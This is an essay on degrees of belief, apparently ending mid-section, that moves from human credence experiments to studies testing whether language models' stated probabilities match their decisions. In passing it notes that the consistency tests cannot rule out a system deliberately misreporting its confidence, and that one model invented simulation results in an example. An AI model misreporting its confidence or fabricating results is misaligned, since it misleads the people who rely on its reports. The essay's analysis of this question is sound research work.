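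Noise can explain part of this without any change in what a person believes. Suppose Colleen has underlying credences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 in the three possibilities, and so 0.8 in going to college. With d = 0.1, her average reports are 0.42, 0.26 and 0.26, which add up to 0.94, while her average report for college as a whole is 0.74. In Costello and Watts's model, the excess is always d multiplied by one less than the number of parts. But their model gives the same average to two descriptions of the same event, so it can't explain why listing the colleges in a single question raises an estimate, or why mentioning oyster knives lowers one. Sampling can explain both if the examples in a question affect which cases come to mind first.

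In another experiment, people considered two gambles on a fair die, one that paid 50 dollars on an even number and one that paid 50 dollars on a 1, 4 or 6. Most correctly gave both gambles a 50 per cent chance, yet even they tended to rate the even-number gamble as more likely to win, and to prefer it. A single stored credence of 0.5 can't explain both their numerical answers and their preference.

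### The filter theory and its critics

Norby replaces stored credences with what he calls proto-credences, which are lasting representations of the possibilities a person thinks might be actual. Before she makes a decision, an automatic process selects a few of these possibilities. She assigns likelihoods only after this selection, dividing them among the selected possibilities. If the process filters out Lot's lottery win, he treats the absence of a car as certain. The selection must be largely automatic, because people who had to decide deliberately what to consider would first have to decide what to consider in making that decision, and so on without end.

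The filter has its own probabilities, because Lot is more likely to think of winning when he is holding the ticket. Norby denies that these are Lot's degrees of belief, whereas Icard identifies a credence with the tendency of a possibility to come up. A passenger who has just seen a film about a plane crash might keep imagining crashes but still board her flight calmly, because she knows that the film is the reason. Her tendency to imagine a crash is a poor measure of her confidence that one will happen. Icard's account therefore needs to specify which samples count, perhaps only those that she would rely on in judging and choosing.

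In a symposium on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Keith Frankish accepted much of the theory. He thought that people have some kind of stable implicit credence, and that their stated credences are less stable, partly because people often decide what to say for the purpose at hand. But he asked whether the argument works against interpretationists, since interpretation aims to find the stable attitudes that best explain behaviour. Another participant raised cases in which people become more confident of a belief after seeing evidence against it. The filter theory might seem to predict the reverse, because the evidence brings the contrary possibility to mind. Norby suggested that such people process the evidence shallowly, so they never treat the contrary possibility as a live one.

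Frankish's question shows how an interpretationist could accept the experiments. An interpreter can predict Lot's behaviour by ascribing to him a lasting appreciation that he might win and a tendency to overlook it in certain circumstances. But the interpreter can't predict it from a single credence without knowing what Lot has in mind. Norby acknowledges that the range of cases in which judgements are unstable is still open. His evidence is strong against the view that a single credence in each proposition guides every decision, but it doesn't show that people's credences in familiar matters, such as tomorrow's weather, vary enough to spoil ordinary predictions.

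### Best guesses and full distributions in perception

The people who forgot their doubt about each robot kept a best guess and lost the rest of the distribution. Perception may work similarly. Dobromir Rahnev argued in 2017 that perceptual decisions don't use full probability distributions, and that a simpler summary, such as the likeliest stimulus and the strength of the evidence for it, could account for the behaviour. The experiments on sight and touch are compatible with this view, because a bell curve's centre and width describe it completely. A person who has an estimate and its reliability from each sense can therefore combine them correctly without keeping anything else.

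Jiwon Yeon and Rahnev tested the idea in 2020 with more than two alternatives. In one experiment, people briefly saw a display of circles in four colours and had to say which colour was most common. In another condition, they learned only after the display had gone that the answer was one of two colours. Someone who had kept the evidence for all four colours could compare those two, but someone who had kept only her best guess would have to guess between them unless it was one of the two.

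Suppose a person chooses the right colour from four options 70 per cent of the time. If she keeps only her best guess, she will still be right on those trials when the options are narrowed to two. On the other 30 per cent of trials, her best guess is wrong. A third of the time it is still one of the two options, so she chooses it and is wrong again. On the remaining 20 per cent of trials she guesses at random and is right half the time, for a total of 80 per cent. If she keeps all the evidence, and the noise in it is normally distributed and equal for each colour, she should be right about 86 per cent of the time. Yeon and Rahnev found that a model that keeps only the best guess fitted people's answers better, and concluded that most sensory information is lost before the decision. The loss may therefore occur late, after the visual system has represented much more than a best guess.

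Brain recordings support a richer representation. Edgar Walker and colleagues (2020) trained monkeys to judge whether a tilted pattern came from a narrow or a broad range of orientations with the same centre. The best answer depends on how uncertain the animal is. Suppose the orientations have a standard deviation of 3 degrees in the narrow category and 15 in the broad one. An animal that sees perfectly should answer "narrow" if the tilt is within 5.5 degrees of the centre. If its estimates scatter around the true tilt with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, it should answer "narrow" whenever its estimate is within about 8.9 degrees of the centre.

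Walker and colleagues decoded a likelihood function from activity in the monkeys' visual cortex on each trial. The function gives the probability of that activity for every possible orientation. It predicted the monkeys' choices better than a model in which only the estimated orientation varied and the uncertainty stayed fixed. This held even among trials with the same true orientation, so the activity carried information about uncertainty beyond what the stimulus determined. But the result requires only that the monkeys' choices reflect a centre and a width that vary from trial to trial, so it is compatible with Rahnev's summary and doesn't show that decisions use the whole shape of the function.

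Long-term expectations may be more detailed. In Houlsby and colleagues' study of familiar faces, replacing a person's inferred distribution with a smooth bell-shaped one made the predictions worse. A person could know in detail which faces are common and still keep only a best guess about a display she saw for a moment. Whether she has "the full distribution" may therefore depend on which part of her mind and which decision we ask about.

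### Thoughts about probability, dispositions and measurement

What these findings imply about credence depends partly on what a credence is. On one view, it is a thought about probability. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends a version on which the thought concerns evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a proposition. On this account, if Amy has a credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived, she thinks there is a 50 per cent probability that it has.

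The view explains why it seems irrational to be 75 per cent confident both that the package has arrived and that it hasn't, since the two thoughts contradict each other if evidential probabilities obey the usual rules. It also easily handles complicated opinions. For example, Amy might think that the package is 50 per cent likely to have arrived if her postman is at least twice as likely to be back from holiday as the post office is to have lost the package. A theory on which degrees belong to the attitude would need either a new kind of attitude for this or a more complex account of her credences as a whole.

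Some agents seem to have credences without any concept of probability. Rowbottom describes a boy who runs across a wooden bridge without hesitation but will only walk across a glass-bottomed one. He acts with less confidence on the glass, but may have no idea that possibilities come in degrees. Similarly, someone whose credence in rain is only a tendency to imagine it may not think about its probability until a question leads her to count how often she imagines rain.

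Another objection grants that Amy has the concept. A well-informed mathematician tells her that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical statement is true. She knows that the evidential probability must therefore be 0 or 1, but she can't tell which. She could reasonably have a credence near 0.5 while being sure that the evidential probability isn't 0.5. Lennertz replies that she can accept that the probability is 0.5, meaning that she relies on it in deciding what to do, without believing it. This avoids the contradiction but raises the question of why she accepts 0.5 rather than 0.2. The natural answer is that she is equally confident of both possibilities, but that confidence seems to be the very credence that her thought about probability was supposed to explain. Jackson (2021), in *Why Credences Are Not Beliefs*, also rejects the reduction of credences to beliefs,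 though she had earlier defended it with Andrew Moon.

A dispositional account can explain the boy on the bridge, because his caution is part of what his low confidence consists in. Its difficulty is that dispositions can conflict, as the gambles on the die show. Carr, in *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction*, treats mental attitudes as clusters of dispositions and descriptions of those attitudes as measurements. Numbers are useful for describing heat because their order matches the order of hotness, but their other features mean nothing, so a day at 80 degrees Fahrenheit isn't twice as hot as one at 40.

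Carr concludes that precise credences, imprecise credences and yes-or-no beliefs about probability are different ways of describing the same dispositions, chosen for their usefulness, with no psychological difference between them. But not every number is equally good. Numbers can measure heat because objects have a stable order of hotness. If a person ranks one event above another under one description and below it under a second, no single number for each event can record both rankings. A theorist who uses a precise credence anyway leaves out something that affects the person's behaviour.

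### What a partial attribution still licenses

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel argues that when a person's words and actions conflict, it is not quite right either to ascribe the belief or to deny it. An observer can treat degrees of belief similarly. Suppose Colleen's judgements imply a credence of anywhere between 0.74 and 0.94 that she will go to college, depending on how the question is put, and her choices vary in the same way. The observer can ascribe that range to her and still make definite predictions. She should pay a deposit on a student room if doing so is worthwhile at any credence above 0.5, and she should keep her job if giving it up now is worthwhile only above 0.97. But if a step is worthwhile only above 0.85, the observer needs to know which possibilities she will have in mind when she decides in order to predict whether she will take it.

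Imprecise credences can also be compared. If Colleen's credence that she will live at home next year ranges from 0.1 to 0.3, and the range for her going to college is entirely above 0.3, an observer can say that she is more confident of going to college, but not exactly how much more.

If an agent's credences about a limited subject are coherent, an interpreter can infer others that she hasn't expressed. Suppose her judgements about the weekend's weather fit together, apart from small errors, and she has credences of 0.3 in "wet and windy" and 0.2 in "wet and still". He can then ascribe to her a credence of 0.5 in rain, and 0.6 in wind given rain. He can't combine her views on the weather with her views on college fees in the same way, because she may never have considered them together. To learn her credence in a claim about both, he would have to ask her or watch her make a decision that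 depends on both, and she might form the credence only then.

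## Do language models act as if they had degrees of belief?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. An experimenter can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation where it can't see its earlier answers. This lets the experimenter count how often the model picks each option, and ask for a probability in one conversation without affecting a decision in another. Nobody could do this with Colleen, because she would remember what she had said.

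Utilities are harder to deal with. It was safe to assume that the students in Pittsburgh wanted 8 dollars, but nobody knows what a language model wants, or how to reward it in a way that matters to it. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose two tests of whether the probability a model states could be the credence behind its decisions, whatever its utilities are.

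### Sufficiency and monotonicity

A model passes the sufficiency test if its stated probability contains all the information about the outcome that shows in its decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a probability of 0.3 of having a disease and, in separate conversations, sends 100 of them for testing. Of those it sends, 45 per cent have the disease, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. The figure of 0.3 is right on average, since 60 of the 200 patients are ill, but the model fails the test. Something in the descriptions led it to select patients who were more likely to have the disease, and its stated probabilities did not reflect that information.

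If the model's credence really were 0.3 for all 200 patients, testing would have the same expected utility for each of them. The model might still test only some of them because its choices are noisy, but noise wouldn't make it test the sick more often than the healthy. Rounding could explain a small gap. If 0.3 stands for any credence between 0.25 and 0.35, and those credences are accurate, the disease rates among tested and untested patients could differ by up to 10 percentage points, but not by 30.

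The monotonicity test checks whether the model's choices shift systematically with the probability it states that a patient is ill. If there are only two options, a higher stated probability should never make the model less likely to choose the one that suits ill patients. A third option, such as deferring the decision, complicates this, because deferrals might first increase and then decrease as the probability rises. Yamin and colleagues therefore score each action by how much better it is when the patient is ill than when she is well. The average score, weighted by how often the model takes each action, should rise with the stated probability.

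For example, let the number be 0 for ruling the disease out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. Suppose that at a stated probability of 0.1 the model rules the disease out for 80 per cent of patients and defers on 20 per cent, so the average is 0.1. At 0.3 it rules the disease out for 40 per cent, defers on 50 per cent and diagnoses 10 per cent, so the average is 0.35. Nobody knows the right numbers for a particular model, so the researchers search for any set that makes the average rise whenever the stated probability rises, and the model fails only if no such set exists.

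Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour matches that of some near-rational agent whose credences are the ones it states. Near-rational agents include those that choose by the softmax rule and those that dislike risk. But many other agents would pass too. A model that always reported the square of its credence, such as 0.25 instead of 0.5, would pass because squaring credences loses no information and preserves their order. Yamin and colleagues also acknowledge that the tests couldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated system.

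The proof allows the value of an action to depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else in the case description. Without that restriction, any behaviour would pass because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, we could assign the highest value, for each description, to whatever the model does.

The restriction means that an honest agent can fail. A doctor might give two patients the same 0.3 probability of having a disease but test only the younger one, who would lose more years of life if the diagnosis were missed. If, unknown to her, the disease affects more than 30% of her younger patients and less than 30% of her older ones, her decisions will carry information about the disease that her honest report lacks. We can't tell from her behaviour alone whether she secretly thinks the younger patient is more likely to be ill. Yamin and colleagues choose to count whatever carries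 information about the outcome as part of belief.

### Diagnosing patients

They applied the tests to four medical tasks. In one, the model judged from electrocardiogram findings and demographic data whether a patient had structural heart disease. In another, it judged from health records whether a patient had diabetes. The other two concerned children with a fever or unexplained crying, and used cases from Bayesian networks built by an expert in paediatric medicine. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. The model stated a probability in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

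The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's GPT-5. They ran GPT-5 both with minimal reasoning and with high reasoning, where it works through the problem in text before answering.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly, Yamin and colleagues predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the predictions' squared error.

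| | Average of the four tasks | Heart disease only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% |

They conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. The average discrepancies support this, and those for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are statistically compatible with zero. But the conclusion understates the discrepancies for heart disease, where even the best model's decisions contained a good deal of information that was missing from its probabilities.

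The monotonicity results were better. Choices rose clearly with the stated probability in nine of the 16 combinations, and six more were consistent with choices that never fell as that probability rose. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed. The researchers also told the models that they would score the probabilities by the quadratic rule. This changed the reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek about as much as asking again did, but it had a larger effect on Llama's.

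### One number behind sixteen answers

A model's stated probability might be a poor measure of a belief that still guides what the model does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore treat stated probabilities as one piece of evidence among several. They estimate a latent belief, a single number for each case, from a model's answers to many different questions, and then check whether that number predicts the model's other answers. The approach resembles cognitive tomography, in which one set of judgements about faces predicted another.

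They tested nine models: Gemma 3 in three sizes (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. There were 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model read a patient's profile and decided whether to screen the patient.
- **Werewolf.** In this party game, most players try to find out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model read the transcript of a game up to a certain point and judged whether a particular player was one.
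- **Social science.** The model read descriptions of two versions of a survey experiment and judged which would produce the higher average result.

Each model gave 16 responses per case, all in separate conversations. Three were reports of how likely the event was: a number, a choice from five verbal labels and a choice from five ranges. The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented four decision problems in three ways each. For one of these problems, the versions were:

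- Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20 per cent.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

An agent that maximises expected points should accept the bet if 4p is greater than 1 − p, so the threshold in all three versions is 20 per cent. The thresholds in the other problems are 5, 10 and 33.3 per cent.

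In Smolin and Wilder's statistical model, the stated probability scatters around the latent belief, z, and the chance of a positive decision is

P(yes) = logistic(a + b × log odds of z)

where a and b are fitted separately for each question, and b must be positive. This is a noisy-choice rule like the softmax. If b is 2 and the threshold is 0.2, for instance, a model says yes half the time when z is 0.2, about 75 per cent of the time when it is 0.3 and about 16 per cent when it is 0.1.

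The formula's simplicity matters because a flexible enough formula could encode any pattern of behaviour in a single number. Smolin and Wilder also tried two latent numbers per case and more flexible curves, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

They fitted the formula on some of the cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three reports and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions by how often they put two cases in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in those models' responses. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower.

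### New instructions and new subjects

These predictions were still about kinds of question that had been used in the fitting. A stricter test, similar to Maloney and Mamassian's, is to predict kinds of decision that had not been used. Smolin and Wilder fitted a version of the formula to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and used it to predict decisions presented in the third way. They did the same with domains, fitting to two and predicting the third, and then predicted decisions where both the presentation and the domain were new.

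For the most capable models, the predictions remained very accurate, with scores near 1 for distinguishing yes from no and about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation explained. Weaker models were much harder to predict this way. An observer who has watched a strong model bet on werewolves can predict when it will screen a patient, using only its estimated belief about the patient and the threshold in the instructions. This transfer between tasks is the study's best evidence for calling the latent number a belief.

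A single stated probability was also enough for most purposes. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, predictions based on it alone achieved over 90 per cent of the improvement on chance achieved by predictions based on all the other responses. For example, if chance gave a score of 0.50 and all the other responses gave 0.90, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86.

A report can be this informative even if the model's decisions seem to contradict it. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.6 but declines a bet that gains 2 points if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. It should accept at any credence above one third. If it declines because it treats every bet as if the threshold were 0.7, its bets still depend on its beliefs, and an observer who knows about the higher threshold can predict them from its reports. Weaker models often behaved this way, requiring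 a higher probability for a bet than for an equivalent decision worded differently. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to those in its instructions, and it showed little sign of this effect.

The predictive success has a less impressive explanation than a lasting belief, which is that the model may form a similar estimate afresh in each conversation. Every prompt told the model to give its reasoning before its answer, so a capable model could write down an estimate of 0.15, compare it with the threshold and decide accordingly. The estimate would then be an explicit representation, but only within the text of that conversation. The model would be like the friend who works out the chance of rain on her sister's birthday only when someone asks.

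### Branching from the same reasoning

Smolin and Wilder tested how much such estimates vary. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain, without asking for a number, and saved five different pieces of reasoning per case. They then continued each piece five times in separate conversations, asking for a probability each time. This gave 750 probabilities for each model in each domain.

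Probabilities that followed the same piece of reasoning tended to be close together. About half of the variation within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning the model was continuing. In a second experiment, with 20 pieces of reasoning per case, the researchers collected all 16 responses after each piece. Responses predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case, sometimes by a wide margin. But responses that followed different reasoning still predicted one another to some extent.

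Training therefore seems to give a model a tendency towards a certain judgement, and a particular run of reasoning moves that judgement up or down. To predict the model's next decision in a conversation, an observer should use the probability it would give in that conversation rather than an average over many conversations. Whether the belief belongs to the model or to the conversation is a further question.

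### Bets, penalties and contracts

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report a larger gap between models' stated confidence and their behaviour in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They conclude that the confidence models state on fixed sets of questions doesn't align with how they behave in interactive settings. One test was whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.7 should be willing to buy a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the event happens, and certainly shouldn't sell one at that price.

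The higher thresholds that Smolin and Wilder found could explain why a model refuses a good bet, but not why it would take the opposite side. Part of the mismatch might come from a change of belief, since an interactive setting gives the model new text to reason from, and the branching experiment shows that this can change its probabilities. Differences in capability probably matter too, since the strongest of Smolin and Wilder's nine models were much more coherent than the others.

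*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a different failure. Models could answer a question or abstain, and were penalised for wrong answers. Their stated confidence was often a useful guide to whether they were right, but they mostly failed to act on it and kept answering when the penalties were high. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining earns nothing, for example, answering is worthwhile only with a credence above 0.9. A model that answers with a credence of 0.7 loses 2 points on average. In the study, abstaining whenever the model's stated confidence was too low would have avoided much of the loss.

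The study suggests that current training and public rankings don't teach models to take account of risk. A strong habit of answering would change a model's choices without changing its credence, just as the habit of reaching left does in the two-box example. But if a model answers almost every question whatever the penalty, an observer can infer very little about its confidence from its choices and has to rely on its stated confidence.

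Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that models' choices matched their confidence much more closely. They first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most gave higher probabilities to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't.

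The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. Success earned 1 dollar and failure cost 1 dollar. The model could decline any contract, and it could see the results of its earlier ones. It could solve half the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

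To find out whether these choices were rational given the models' stated confidence, Barkan and colleagues looked for the confidence at which each model switched from declining to accepting. They allowed this threshold, p, to depend on how much money the model had, w. At the threshold an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

and therefore

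u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

With a threshold of 0.6, the utility gained by winning a dollar is only two thirds of the utility lost by losing one. This calculation takes the credences as given and derives the utilities, which reverses the usual inference. All the models were risk-averse.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational, and that the models did badly because they were too optimistic. They give two reasons: a threshold predicted nearly all of each model's decisions, and the calculated utilities always rose with money. But the equation guarantees that the utilities rise, because (1 − p) ÷ p is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1. The threshold result is a real test only for models that declined a fair number of contracts. If a model accepts 95 per cent of them, a threshold of zero predicts 95 per cent of its decisions.

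The answer format also made it easy for the model's decision to agree with its stated likelihood of success, because the model had to give both in the same line and decided just after writing the figure. Yamin and colleagues kept probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. The contract study is therefore good evidence that some models use a confidence they have just stated, but weak evidence that they would use the same confidence if nobody had asked for it.

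### Coherence within and across conversations

Smolin and Wilder fit one number to each proposition separately, so even a perfect fit between latent beliefs and decisions would not show whether the beliefs are coherent. In one of their Werewolf games, the model takes the view of one player, and two of the other six players must be werewolves. A coherent agent's credences in the six claims "this player is a werewolf" therefore add up to 2. If a model had a credence of 0.5 for each player, the total would be 3, and an opponent could make a Dutch book against it. Each credence could still perfectly predict the model's decisions about that player.

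In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that language models made incoherent judgements in simple cases with two events. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of real events, such as whether a film would get a score of 95 per cent or higher on a review site. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 scenarios and checked three requirements: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, an event shouldn't be more probable than another that includes it, and the probabilities of a complete set of alternatives should add up to 1.

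When the models gave each probability in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and requirement had violations in more than half the scenarios. Violations fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma when the models gave all the related probabilities in one conversation.

Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the rules but have no lasting representation shared between conversations. But random variation could produce much of the same result. If a model's reports for an event scatter around 0.6, it might give 0.57 under one description of the event and 0.64 under another, which is enough for a small Dutch book. Averaging reports from many conversations would show whether the underlying tendencies are coherent. Costello and Watts found such coherence in people whose individual reports were biased. Agreement within one conversation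 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because once a model has given France 0.3, it can fit its other figures to that one, whether or not it had coherent credences beforehand.

A model's ability to act coherently seems partly separate from its ability to give coherent probabilities to different propositions. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's probability of disease equalled the average of its probabilities given each value of some further fact about the patient, weighted by the probability it gave each value. For example, if a patient has a 30 per cent chance of being a smoker, and the probability of disease is 0.4 for smokers and 0.1 for others, the overall probability should be 0.19. The models departed considerably from this rule, and those whose decisions best matched their reports did not necessarily follow it more closely.

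A model's earlier answers in a conversation can also influence its later ones. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) studies how a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly when it can see its previous answers. The paper measures belief by the probability that the model will produce each answer, rather than by a probability the model states. This measure is close to Icard's idea of credence as a propensity to sample.

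The model's own answers are not new evidence, so its probability for an answer should stay the same on average after it writes them. If its probability for answer B starts at 0.6, rises to 0.8 after it writes B and falls to 0.5 after it writes anything else, the average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. This is higher than 0.6, so the model's probability for B rises on average without new evidence. The study found this kind of drift in the early answers.

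### Updating with and without reasoning

An experimenter can test how a model updates without knowing the right answer, by comparing its new probability with the one that follows from its other judgements. For example, the umbrella-carrier's figures for rain and dark clouds imply a new probability of 0.5, so if a model gave the same figures and then answered 0.7, its answers would be inconsistent. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons over sets of four hypotheses and concluded that the models' probabilistic beliefs are not consistently Bayesian.

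An earlier paper, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), compared models from five families that had been trained only to predict text. The larger and more capable models changed their probabilities in closer agreement with Bayes' rule. However, the paper measured agreement by correlation, so a model could score well by making its largest changes in the right places, even if all its changes were too small.

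Filbry and colleagues separated the effect of reasoning from that of the model. In one task, the model had to identify an invented protein from experimental results, and the prompt supplied every probability it needed. In one example, four proteins were equally likely at first. An experiment's result was about 29 times as probable for one protein as for a second, and almost impossible for the other two. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first protein should rise to 29 ÷ 30, or about 0.967.

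| | Leading protein | Nearest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.967 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 4 31B without reasoning | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 0.967 | 0.033 |

Without reasoning, Gemma picked the right protein but was far too cautious. Filbry and colleagues tested five models without reasoning (two versions of Gemma 4, two of Qwen, and Phi-4), and all of them updated badly. An ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments ended up assigning the right answer a probability over 30 percentage points higher than theirs. The three newer models could also run with reasoning, and when they did, they came close to the correct probabilities however many experiments they had seen.

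A harder version required a calculation with no exact solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and in one example it made up the results, giving a protein a probability of 0.847 when the correct value was about 0.26. When the researchers let it write and run code, it carried out the simulation and gave 0.266.

These results show that models can apply Bayes' rule to figures in a prompt, but a statistician can do that without updating her own opinions by the same rule. The researchers' other task, a guessing game in which the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal, gives better evidence of a model's own judgements. The researchers derived the standard for comparison from the probabilities the model itself gave for each answer. Suppose the model starts with equal credences in otter and dog, and thinks a "yes" to one question is twice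 as likely for an otter as for a dog, and a "yes" to another is three times as likely. If both answers are "yes", it should then consider the otter six times as probable as the dog.

Without reasoning, the models soon departed from the probabilities their own judgements implied. Reasoning brought all three newer models much closer to those probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. So if such a model reasons before it answers, an observer who knows how it judges individual pieces of evidence can predict fairly well what it will conclude from several.

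## What limits our judgement of what an artificial system believes?

When a language model's stated probabilities predict its decisions, it is natural to say that the model is, for example, 80 per cent confident that a patient is ill. Researchers were already making such statements in 2022. Two years later, Keeling and Street, both at Google Research, asked whether these statements were justified. They defended three claims:

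- When researchers ascribe a degree of confidence to a model, they mean it literally.
- It is plausible that language models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
- Even if models have credences, the usual methods may fail to measure them, so the figures researchers give may be generally false.

When researchers say "the model is 80 per cent confident", they seem to mean that the model has confidence of its own. Someone could deny the first claim by treating the phrase as shorthand for how likely the model is to produce a certain word, but researchers ascribe confidence about films and diseases as well as about words. They also seem to mean more than that the model produces a useful number. Many of them want models to be honest about their own confidence, and warn against a model that merely imitates a well-calibrated person. That warning would make little sense if they thought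 a model had no confidence of its own.

The second claim rests on an argument from explanation. Some models can move around a simulated space using commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about what is where might explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in text, which require no credences. Keeling and Street wrote before the 2026 experiments in which models' reports predicted their bets. Those experiments make it more likely that strong models have states that function in some ways like credences. However, the third claim raises separate problems about how to get a number from a model's answers.

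### The temperature problem

Researchers commonly measure a model's confidence by asking for it, by repeating a question and counting the answers, or by looking up the probability the model gives the word "yes" before it answers. All three measures depend on how the model produces text. The model calculates a raw score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A model that reports 75 per cent confidence could therefore have reported something else, and Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly reveal a credence. But the random choice only makes a single report noisy, and they accept that a cluster of reports around 95 per cent would be better evidence.

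The clustering depends on settings that the user chooses, however. The most important is the temperature, T, which controls how strongly the model favours tokens with high scores. With two possible answers, A and B,

P(A) = logistic((score of A − score of B) ÷ T)

Suppose A's score is higher than B's by 1.

| Temperature | Model answers A | Model answers B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
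| 2 | 62% | 38% |

An observer who counted answers would infer a credence of 0.88, 0.73 or 0.62 in A, depending on the temperature T, although the model was the same each time. This is the softmax rule with b equal to 1 ÷ T, but here the user controls the noise. Another common setting restricts the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a limit. At a temperature of 1 and a limit of 70 per cent, A exceeds the limit by itself, so the model would answer A every time.

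Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, may be privileged. Training at that temperature adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next, and other temperatures distort the estimates the model has learned. For the same reason, they recommend letting the model choose from all tokens.

This is a good reply for a model trained only to predict text. Training usually penalises the model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, which is a proper scoring rule. The probabilities at temperature 1 are therefore the model's own estimates, but of what comes next in a text. If 30 per cent of writers credit a film to the wrong director, a perfect predictor gives the wrong name a probability of 0.3, even if it has excellent evidence of who directed the film.

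The reply is weaker for the models that most people use, because companies train them further to give answers that people rate highly. If people prefer firm answers, this training might increase the difference between the scores of A and B from 1 to 2. At temperature 1, the model would then answer A 88 per cent of the time instead of 73 per cent, and only a temperature of 2 would restore the original rate. We could describe the further training as making the model more confident or as only making it answer more firmly, and the choice of temperature doesn't settle which description is right.

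The problem affects the exact figures more than the comparisons between them. Changing the temperature multiplies the log odds of A over B by the same factor for every question, so if the model favours A more strongly on one question than on another, it does so at any temperature. An observer who knows the temperature can also convert 88 per cent at 0.5 back into 73 per cent at 1. This conversion doesn't work if the model reasons before it answers, because the temperature then also affects its reasoning. Smolin and Wilder collected all their responses at temperature 1, but their predictions didn't depend on treating the frequency of an answer as a credence.

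### Probabilities of words

A language model gives probabilities to tokens, but credences are in propositions. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and its probabilities for the next token are these:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "Sure", "absolutely" and other ways of agreeing | 0.20 |
| "No" and other ways of denying it | 0.10 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
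| Irrelevant words, such as "triangle" | 0.08 |

The simplest rule takes the probability that the model answers "yes", 0.50, as its credence that Fincher directed the film, but this ignores other ways of agreeing. Including those gives 0.70. By the same rule, the model's credence that Fincher didn't direct the film is 0.10, so the two credences add up to only 0.80 instead of 1. Dividing 0.70 by 0.80 fixes this and gives 0.875, but it leaves out "probably", which clearly expresses a view about the question. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to include it, because a 12 per cent chance of answering "probably" combines the probability of the answer with the confidence that the word expresses. Rewording the question can also change all these probabilities.

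Keeling and Street are right that a credence can't consist in any of these rules. A rule might still be a useful measure, and an observer could compare the rules by how well their figures predict the model's decisions. That would give a reason to prefer one rule, but it wouldn't explain how a credence inside the model would affect its choice of words, which is the explanation Keeling and Street ask for.

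### When the goals are unknown

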